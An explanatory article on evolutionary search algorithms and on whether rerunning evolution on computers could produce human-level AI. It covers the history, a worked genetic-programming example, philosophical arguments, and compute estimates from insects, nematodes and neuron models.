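# Could evolutionary search produce human-level intelligence, and how much computation would it take?

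## What is evolutionary search, and how does it work?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for solutions to a problem by imitating natural selection. The computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one on a test, and makes new candidates by copying the better ones with random changes. The user supplies only the test and the material from which the computer makes candidates, and doesn't need to know beforehand what a good solution looks like.

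Natural selection turned the first nervous systems into human brains without anyone setting a test. Some researchers have therefore argued that a large enough evolutionary search on computers could also produce human-level intelligence, and have tried to estimate how much computation it would take. Their estimates range from about 10^38 to about 10^60 arithmetic operations, depending on what they count. Both the argument and the estimates depend on how such a search works and which steps take up its computing time.

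The idea of evolutionary search is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search", and in 1950 he sketched one in which an experimenter builds a simple "child" machine, teaches it, sees how well it learns, then tries another. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, quote his comparison with evolution, in which the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

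Working systems followed in the 1960s. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states, and John Holland developed genetic algorithms, the subject of his 1975 book. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began evolution strategies, which *Selective-Candidate Framework with Similarity Selection Rule for Evolutionary Optimization* (2017) traces to the Technical University of Berlin in 1964. Eiben and Schoenauer write in *Evolutionary Computing* that these lines of work developed separately for about 15 years, and that researchers have treated them as variants of one technology only since the early 1990s. Cramer (1985) introduced tree-shaped programs. John Koza, who reports in *Genetic Programming* (1998) that he did his first run in October 1987, then established genetic programming as a field with his 1992 book.

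### The loop

All the dialects run the same loop.

1. The computer makes a population of genomes, usually at random. A genome is the stored description of one candidate: a string of bits, a list of numbers, a small program.
2. It builds each candidate from its genome.
3. It runs each candidate and gives it a score. The rule or test that produces the score is the fitness function.
4. It selects parents, favouring those with better scores.
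5. It makes children from the parents by mutation (a random change to one genome) and recombination, also called crossover (a mixture of parts from two genomes).
6. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the computer returns to step 2. It stops when some candidate is good enough or the time runs out.

Step 2 is easy to overlook because in some systems the genome already is the candidate. In others, the two look nothing alike. McDermott and O'Reilly describe Cartesian genetic programming, in which the genome is a row of whole numbers in groups of three. If x, y and z are inputs 0, 1 and 2, and multiplication is function 2, then the group 0-1-2 means "multiply input 0 by input 1", which builds x × y. Mutation changes a number in the genome, but the fitness function scores the finished formula. Similarly, in living things, mutation alters DNA while selection acts on bodies.

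*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) points out that the fitness function is the main, and often the only, way for the user to specify what the search should find. A search for a circuit that amplifies a signal and a search for one that removes its low frequencies can use the same components, mutations and population, and differ only in how they score the circuits.

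The most common method for step 4 today is the tournament, in which the computer draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Only rank counts, so a candidate a hundred times better than the rest gains no more than one that is slightly better. Under the older roulette-wheel method, a candidate's chance of breeding is proportional to its score, so one outstanding candidate can fill the population with its descendants within a few generations. This is called premature convergence, and it is a problem because a population of near-copies takes as much computation to score as a varied one but explores almost no new possibilities.

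Mutation restores variety, but large mutations destroy what selection has gained, and a search with only mutation is a random walk. Most mutations should therefore leave the child close to its parent. Eiben and Schoenauer concede that there is little theory on how to find the right balance. Most users find it by trial and error, sometimes with dozens of runs for each setting.

### Four families of method

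The families differ mainly in what a genome is, and this decides what mutation and recombination can mean.

Genetic algorithms, the branch of evolutionary search that Holland developed, use strings, which in the standard version are made of bits. Mutation flips a bit. Recombination can cut two strings at the same place and join the front of one to the back of the other. For example, cutting 110010 and 001111 in the middle can give 110111. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), Holland copied nature because natural selection removes the need to specify in advance every feature of a problem and every action that solves it.

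Genetic programming evolves programs. Strings are a poor way to represent them, because a random change to a line of ordinary program text nearly always produces something that will not run. In *A Representation for the Adaptive Generation of Simple Sequential Programs*, Cramer (1985) required that every random change leave a well-formed program, whether or not it was useful. Trees meet this requirement, because each operation sits above the things it operates on and any branch can replace any other. The drawing shows subtree crossover in an example from Poli and colleagues, with the cuts in square brackets.

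```
   (x + y) + 3       (y + 1) × (x ÷ 2)       (x ÷ 2) + 3

        +                    ×                    +
       / \                 /   \                 / \
     [+]  3               +    [÷]              ÷   3
     / \                 / \   / \             / \
    x   y               y   1 x   2           x   2

   one parent          other parent             child
```

The branch x ÷ 2 from one parent has replaced x + y in a copy of the other. McDermott and O'Reilly list subtree crossover among Koza's probable key innovations, although Cramer's tree language already had a crossover that swapped subtrees. Koza's place in the history rests more firmly on his demonstrations on many test problems. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counts at least 76 results that rival human work.

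A tree can contain only the operations and inputs that the user has provided, which limits what the search can find. For example, a finite tree of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can approximate the exponential function but never equal it. Poli and colleagues call a set of building blocks sufficient if some combination of them solves the problem, and they warn that a user can be certain of this only when theory or earlier experience proves it.

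Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers. *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026), a German work on pedestrian flows, describes the first experiment, which was physical rather than simulated. Rechenberg and Schwefel put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least resistance. The genome was the list of angles at the joints. They changed an angle at random, kept the new shape if it did no worse, and otherwise went back to the old one. The child is x + N(0, σ), where x is the parent's list and N(0, σ) is a list of random numbers that average zero and have typical size σ. Small changes are much more common than large ones under this rule, as in biology. Later versions keep many parents and children, put σ itself into the genome so that mutation size also evolves, or move the parent towards an average of its better offspring.

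Neuroevolution is evolutionary search over neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. The search may alter the weights, the pattern of connections, or both. NEAT, a well-known method from 2002, lists every unit and connection in the genome and lets mutation add new ones. It divides the population into species so that a new structure has time to improve before it competes with older, better-tuned ones. *TRON* (2026) notes that listing every connection becomes impractical for large networks. The alternative is an indirect encoding, in which the genome holds a compact rule that generates the network, so a small genome can produce a large network with repeated parts. However, a small change to the rule may change the network chaotically, which makes some indirect encodings hard to improve, according to *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete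 Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025).

### One generation by hand

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 1 when x is 0, 3 when x is 1, and 7 when x is 2. The formula x² + x + 1 does this, but the computer is given only the three points. A formula's fitness is its total error, the sum of the distances between its outputs and the correct values, so lower is better. The four starting formulas come from an example run in Poli and colleagues, who scored them on 21 points instead of three.

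| Starting formula | x = 0 (want 1) | x = 1 (want 3) | x = 2 (want 7) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |

The computer now chooses each parent through a tournament of two, in which it may draw the same formula twice. The chances of winning are 7/16 for x × x + 1, 5/16 for x + 1, 3/16 for 2 + 0 and 1/16 for x, which wins only if it is drawn twice. Suppose the computer starts the next generation by copying x × x + 1 unchanged. It then mutates 2 + 0 by replacing the 2 with a random branch, x ÷ x. It crosses x + 1 with x by replacing the 1 with x. Finally, it crosses x × x + 1 with x + 1 by replacing one x in the multiplication with the whole of x + 1.

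| New formula | x = 0 (want 1) | x = 1 (want 3) | x = 2 (want 7) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × x + 1 (copy) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| x ÷ x + 0 (mutation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 2 + 6 = 8 |
| x + x (crossover) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| (x + 1) × x + 1 (crossover) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The last formula multiplies out to x² + x + 1, so the search is over. The average error fell from 5.75 to 4, even though the mutation was harmful. (At x = 0 the mutant divides 0 by 0. Genetic programming systems commonly define the result as 1, because otherwise a random program could halt the run.) Whether a mutation helps or harms depends on the test. On the 21 points between −1 and 1 that Poli and colleagues used, the same mutation reduced the error from 17.98 to 11.0.

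Success after one generation was luck, and Poli and colleagues call their own run atypical for the same reason. If every node of a tree is equally likely to be the cut point, about one crossover in 27 between these four formulas produces a perfect score. A perfect score shows only that a formula is correct at the three points tested. The formula x³ − 2x² + 3x + 1 passes through the same points, so it would also score perfectly, but at x = 3 it gives 19 where x² + x + 1 gives 13.

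### The contrast with gradient descent

Engineers train most of today's neural networks by gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. They write the network's error as a smooth function of its weights, calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For a single weight w with error (w − 3)², the error and its slope are both 4 at w = 5, so a step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 4.6 and the error to 2.56. An evolution strategy would add a random number to w and keep the change only if the error fell, so it would discard about half of its small changes. Each gradient calculation gives the direction in which to move every weight, while each evolutionary trial gives only a score, and this difference matters far more with a billion weights than with one. But gradient descent works only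 when the error has a slope. Evolutionary search can handle choices without one, such as whether a connection exists, because it needs only what McDermott and O'Reilly call "black-box" feedback, a number from a test whose workings may be unknown. Eiben and Schoenauer advise against competing with fast numerical methods where those apply, and consider evolution useful where they fail.

### What a search costs

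The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. Multiplying speed by running time gives the total FLOP, so a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^18 FLOP in 1,000 seconds. Because totals vary so widely, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, the estimates of 10^38 and 10^60 FLOP for a search that produces a mind differ by 22 orders of magnitude.

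One run of an evolutionary search costs roughly

total FLOP = generations × population × FLOP per evaluation

where an evaluation is everything that the computer does to score one candidate. The worked example had two generations of four formulas. With subtraction and division also counted as one FLOP each, an evaluation took 9.5 FLOP on average, and the whole run took 2 × 4 × 9.5 = 76. For genetic programming Poli and colleagues break the last term into the size of the program times the number of test cases, and they multiply the whole by the number of runs. The extra factor is there because a run can fail by chance. Eiben and Schoenauer regard the result of any single run as meaningless and recommend more than 15.

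The formula leaves out the computation used for breeding, meaning selection, mutation and recombination. This usually matters little, since fitness computation takes 99% of the total in most real-world problems, according to Eiben and Schoenauer. A rough calculation shows why, using a case where each candidate must run for a while before it can be judged. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) reports experiments that evolved networks to play Atari games and a driving game. Each generation had 512 networks, the best 16 became parents, and the search ran for 300 generations, for a total of 153,600 evaluations.

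A search of that size could evolve networks with a million weights. One decision by such a network takes about 2 million FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Mutating all the weights takes perhaps 10 million FLOP, if generating each random number takes ten operations. The test for each network could be a single decision, a game of 1,000 decisions, or a year of life at 20 decisions a second. In the year-long test the network also learns, which we assume triples the work.

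| What a candidate does before it gets a score | FLOP per evaluation | FLOP for the whole search | Breeding's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 2 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^11, plus breeding | 83% |
| A game of 1,000 decisions | 2 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^14 | 0.5% |
| A year of life with learning | 4 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^20 | about 3 parts in a billion |

Evaluating each candidate over a year of life instead of a game raises the total computation about two-million-fold, while the network, the population and the number of generations stay the same. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s with full efficiency would finish the search with games in a third of a second, and the search with lives in about a week. More efficient mutation or bookkeeping would save almost no computation in the second case, so a substantial reduction would require fewer evaluations, shorter lives or smaller candidates.

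Turing's child machine belongs in the bottom row of the table because the experimenter has to teach it before judging its abilities. A human brain belongs there too, since its abilities hardly show at birth. Simulating a long life takes time as well as FLOP. The 512 members of a generation can run in parallel on separate processors, but the generations must run one after another because the children's genomes depend on their parents' scores. If each life took a real year, 300 generations would take 300 years on any number of machines, so the computer would have to simulate lives much faster than real time.

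## Does human evolution show that such a search could produce a mind?

Turing (1950) proposed the child machine to save labour. He guessed that a computer would need at most about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed for fifty years could fill that storage if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to program a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then teach it.

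Turing's plan included an evolutionary search because the first child machine would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter would have to select among many. He expected this search to be faster than natural evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter could measure it sooner. The experimenter also wouldn't have to wait for useful random mutations, since someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it. Both reasons depend on the experimenter's intelligence, so they support a guided search better than a blind one. Turing didn't offer evolution as proof that the plan would work, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

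In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated evolution as evidence. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he argued that animal brains show the same about intelligence. He wrote that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature, and that anything that evolved is not impossibly difficult to design. Both statements make the same claim, so neither supports the other.

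Moravec argued that natural selection and engineers face the same limit, because the number of ways to arrange a set of components grows exponentially with the number of components. Both can get around this limit by building in stages. For example, thirty components with two settings each have about a billion arrangements, but settling them in three groups of ten takes at most 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 trials. If natural selection reached the brain through such stages, engineers can work in stages too. However, the shortcut works only if each group of ten can be evaluated before the other groups are finished, and Moravec didn't show that engineers would find such stages quickly. He suggested that machines might reach human equivalence by the following decade, which was far too early.

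The existence of human minds proves that intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show which ideas AI researchers are missing. John McCarthy, a computer scientist who commented on a related paper of Moravec's, doubted that processing power was the main obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that the AI ideas of the time might not be adequate even with a billion times the computing power.

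Engineers built aircraft without repeating the evolutionary search that produced birds. An imaginary sceptic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes a similar argument about flight, saying that because evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, engineers might also have had to breed flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The essay's data instead support forecasting flight from the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Flight shows that engineers need not always repeat evolution's work, but it is only one case. Aircraft designers could also measure the lift of a model wing directly, and there is no agreed equivalent for intelligence.

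In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can produce it, then people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a version in which evolution worked "mechanically and non-miraculously", which rules out supernatural help. They count Chalmers among those who think such AI is feasible within this century, but in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentaries on his article, he uses "before long" to mean roughly "within centuries".

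### Two arguments with the same starting point

Chalmers's second premise combines a judgment about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence with a judgment about how engineers compare with evolution. Shulman and Bostrom separate these judgments and distinguish two arguments that are easy to confuse.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
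| Shared premises | Evolution produced human intelligence. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same two premises. |
| Premises found only here | If the task is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. If it is not extremely difficult, they will probably do it before long. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as the relevant part of evolution involved. |
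| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long, by some method. | Genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence. |

Shulman and Bostrom explain "non-hard" by contrasting two possible worlds. In one, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, and human-level intelligence develops on one in 10^1000 planets with life. We can't tell from human evolution alone which world we live in, because anyone who asks must come from a planet where intelligence developed.

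Turing had made a similar assumption about learning. He recommended that a learning machine try some things at random, because he thought a very large number of behaviours would satisfy its teacher. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 does, so random guessing takes 149 attempts on average, while counting up from 51 takes 31. If ten numbers in the range had worked, random guessing would have taken about 15. The number of attempts a blind search needs therefore depends on how common the solutions are, and nobody knows how common minds are among possible programs.

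The argument from problem difficulty depends mainly on the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs evidence from somewhere else, since what natural selection achieved is not evidence of how clever engineers are. Someone who expects engineers to solve even problems that would defeat blind selection does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect success whether or not selection had solved this problem. The argument can therefore persuade only people with moderate confidence in engineers, who trust them to match a blind process but not to solve every problem.

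The philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to keep that confidence moderate in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He mainly disputes a different claim, defended by both Chalmers and Bostrom, that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so he does not dispute the conclusion of the evolutionary argument. But he argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

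If AI research follows the same course, a problem that is not extremely difficult could still take a long time to solve. Thorstad's point therefore has most force against the step from "not extremely difficult" to "before too long", which Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant. He concedes that falling returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The disagreement is then about how far beyond current knowledge human-level AI is, which the evidence from evolution was supposed to help us judge.

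Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for relying on a single case, the difference between Turing and an average person, to claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Human evolution is a single case as well. Thorstad's rule that physical possibility is not enough to make a forecast credible should also apply to the argument from evolution, though less strictly. He aims the rule at a prediction of sustained, explosive growth, which is much bolder than a prediction that engineers will match something that already exists.

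The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less from engineers, but it requires an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that enough will be available. They find that a straightforward rerun of evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the trend of regular doublings in computer performance. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, whereas natural selection also drove other processes, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom find no good basis for estimating how much computation this would save. Without such an estimate, they say, we have to rely on the argument from problem difficulty.

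This argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the candidates face comparably useful tests. Without them, the same amount of selection would not give comparable results. A search that rewarded only chess could run for as many generations as evolution did and produce only chess players. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but the history of life gives no direct evidence, because no animal evolved in such an environment.

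### Possible, reliable and affordable

Both arguments end in a forecast, and the forecast combines three claims. A search is possible in principle if some finite run of it could produce a mind. It is reliable if a large share of runs would do so. It is affordable if someone could pay for as many runs as success is likely to take. If each run costs C and has an independent probability p of success, then on average

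total cost of a success = C ÷ p

A search that works once in a thousand runs takes, on average, a thousand times as much computation as a single run. In the world where intelligence is extremely rare, a run that simulates one living planet has a 10^-1000 chance of success. Such a search is still possible in principle, but it would need more computation than anyone could ever supply.

If any program can match a human mind, it is almost trivial that an evolutionary search could find one. Suppose Turing was right that 10^9 binary digits are enough for such a program. A computer that printed random strings of that length would have at least one chance in 2^(10^9), or about one in 10^301,000,000, of printing a suitable program at each attempt. If it never stopped, it would almost certainly print one eventually. An evolutionary search could do the same through lucky mutations, as long as mutation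 can reach every possible genome. Human evolution is more interesting as evidence about how reliable such a search is and how much computation it needs, because selection produced human minds in a few billion years on one planet. But we see only a case where evolution succeeded, and don't know how many others failed.

### Can a computer do what a brain does?

Even the weak claim assumes that some program can do what a brain does. The usual reason for believing this is that a brain follows physical laws, and a computer can calculate their effects as precisely as needed. With enough time and memory, it could therefore simulate a brain, or a whole planet of evolving animals. The search also needs sufficient building blocks, because a genome that can describe only small networks will never produce a brain, however long the search runs.

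Some critics deny that a computer can match a brain. Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote a commentary on Chalmers's article, holds that people can do things no ordinary computer can. Like the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, he has appealed to Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving truths of arithmetic leaves some of them unproved. Chalmers replies that these arguments fail, and that even if brains do use natural processes no computer can reproduce, engineers could perhaps use the same processes in an artificial system.

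Under this second reply, a machine built on unusual physics might equal a human even if an evolutionary search on ordinary computers could never produce a program that did. If Bringsjord is right, the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails, but the argument from problem difficulty could still hold, because it doesn't depend on a particular method or kind of hardware.

The philosopher John Searle objects for another reason, arguing that a program could reproduce all of a person's behaviour and still understand nothing. Shulman and Bostrom can accept this because they define human-level AI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Being selected would not show whether such an AI also understands or experiences anything, since a fitness function would give the same score to two candidates that behave alike.

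Other commentators on Chalmers's article think that AI would leave out something essential. Susan Greenfield emphasises understanding, Francis Heylighen the body, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can give a machine a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. He accepts that this may take more resources, but not that it makes AI impossible. Turing thought that a machine could manage without much of a body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But her case is weaker evidence about evolution, because she inherited a brain that had evolved in animals with working eyes and ears.

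Arkady Plotnitsky objects that brains, and the history that produced them, may be too complex to reproduce in the time Chalmers allows. Chalmers thinks three centuries should be enough for brains: one to simulate cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for bodies and surroundings. He calls these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Evolution is harder to judge, because its hundreds of millions of years involve far more complexity than a brain does. Chalmers answers that a search only has to resemble that history in the ways that matter, and could reach intelligence by a quite different route. He admits that he has no decisive argument that such a shortcut exists, but he would be surprised if it didn't.

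Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of these doubts about complexity and because humans may have been extremely lucky to evolve. He relies mainly on brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software. Emulation starts from an existing design, so its prospects don't depend on how hard it was for evolution to find that design.

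## How much computation did animal brains perform over evolutionary history?

In a rerun of evolution, scoring would take nearly all the computing time, because the computer would have to simulate each animal's brain for as long as the animal lived. The two best-known estimates of the cost therefore add up the work of every animal brain since the first nervous systems. Both multiply the same three quantities:

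total FLOP = number alive at one time × FLOP/s for each one × seconds of evolution

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, and their results are equivalent to about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) counts animals and gets about 10^41 FLOP.

### A count based on insects

Shulman and Bostrom first ask how much of evolution an engineer would need to repeat. Computers run on electricity, so an engineer wouldn't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all the selection on Earth. If the ideas that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and excludes most organisms, because they have no nervous system. The world has about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus),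 but only about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people.

Shulman and Bostrom base their count on insects, which make up much of the weight of animal life on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom give every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and reach 10^25. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so people had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

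The FLOP/s needed to simulate a neuron depend on how much detail the simulation includes. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the cell into many connected pieces, requires 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could take only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, 100 to 1,000 times less than the extremely simple model.

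Finally, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the computer simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than real time. The required speed is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s for one neuron. Multiplying this speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation. Allowing ten years instead of one would cut the required speed to a tenth but leave the total unchanged.

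| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than their own inputs imply. A speed of 10^31 FLOP/s would be enough only if a neuron took a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one addition about every 17 minutes. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for group models twice would give exactly this result, though the paper doesn't show the steps. The mistake matters because the figure of about 10^38 FLOP for a rerun comes from a year at 10^31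 FLOP/s. Correcting it raises the lowest total to 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

Some of the inputs are also on the high side. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, and insects for less than half a billion. If the average insect had 5,000 neurons instead of 100,000, the insects' contribution would be a twentieth as large. But these corrections are small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the models that require the least and the most computation.

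### A count based on nematodes

Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when AI would have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities. One of these, the evolution anchor, was all the computation performed by animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

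She dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from the other organisms with complex cells, because virtually all animals have neurons. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds. For the number alive at one time she uses nematodes, a phylum of small worms, whose population she puts at 10^20 to 10^22. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. She allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second. The total is then

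10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The same total can be written as generations × population × FLOP per evaluation, the formula for an evolutionary search. Suppose a nematode generation lasts 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Then 10^16 seconds contain 10^10 generations of 10^21 worms, and each worm's brain performs 10^10 FLOP in its life. If the worms lived half as long, there would be twice as many lives, each with half the computation. The total therefore doesn't depend on the length of a generation, whose average over 600 million years is unknown.

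Cotra uses nematodes to represent the whole animal kingdom, relying on a survey of wild-animal numbers which implies that the animals with the smallest brains perform about as much computation in total as those with the largest. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, compared with 10^25 for nematodes. However, there have been billions of people only very recently, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. At the pre-agricultural maximum of 10^7 people, humanity performed only a thousandth as much computation as nematodes.

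Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, says the calculation treats all animals except nematodes as a rounding error. (It also gives the total as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.) That treatment is fair for early humans but less so for insects. Cotra's figure for a worm works out to 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^19 insects with fruit fly brains would perform three times as much computation as the nematodes. If the insects had 5,000 neurons each, they would perform about a sixth as much as the nematodes.

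Including insects would therefore at most quadruple the total. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere also finds it plausible that small and large brains contribute similar amounts. He objects that neurons need surroundings to respond to, and that simulating those surroundings would take extra computation.

### Why the totals differ

With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. This ratio is the product of three differences in the inputs. Shulman and Bostrom use a period of a billion years, three times as long as Cotra's 10^16 seconds. They count 10^25 neurons, 33 times the 3 × 10^23 in her worms, and they allow 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 30 times her figure.

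The next table changes one input of Cotra's calculation at a time, except in the last row, which replaces the worms with an invented average for the human lineage.

| Change | Total FLOP | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million years without rounding | 2 × 10^41 | 2 times |
| A billion years | 3 × 10^41 | 3 times |
| 10^20 nematodes | 10^40 | a tenth |
| 10^22 nematodes | 10^42 | 10 times |
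| 10^25 neurons, as in Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10^42 | 33 times |
| Simple neuron model | 3 × 10^42 | 30 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 4 × 10^45 | 36,000 times |
| Multicompartmental model | 4 × 10^48 to 4 × 10^49 | 36 million to 360 million times |
| 10^9 animals at 10^10 FLOP/s each | 10^35 | a millionth |

Better fossil evidence or more accurate counts of worms would change the estimated total by about a factor of ten. The larger disagreements are about how much computation a neuron needs and which animals to include.

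### How much computation does a neuron need?

A neuron does not perform floating-point operations, so researchers have to estimate how many would reproduce what it does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can perform. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which supplied the brain figures for Cotra's forecast.

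The usual method is to estimate how many signals arrive at the brain's synapses each second and multiply by the computation needed to simulate each arrival. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses to its synapses, where they release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to send a pulse. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a pulse reaches each one between once every ten seconds and twice a second, which makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to simulate, simulating all of them would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this range plausible. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

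He compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer who works out how many bricks could replace the steel might find that 100,000 are enough, but a better design could need far fewer. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain's own methods can show that a certain amount of computation is enough, but not that it is the minimum. It also doesn't show how hard it would be to create the software, which would have to be found by evolutionary search.

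Other methods give a rough check. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Landauer's principle, the physical law that sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 10^22 erasures per second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. Even if it is sound, the limit is seven orders of magnitude above his central figure.

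Earlier estimates vary much more. Those Carlsmith collected range from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, the highest being what it would take to simulate the random behaviour of single molecules. An informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation favoured a level of detail that would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which is entirely above Carlsmith's own range. But people who want to copy a particular brain may need more detail than people who only want to match its abilities, and he suspects the workshop attracted an unrepresentative group.

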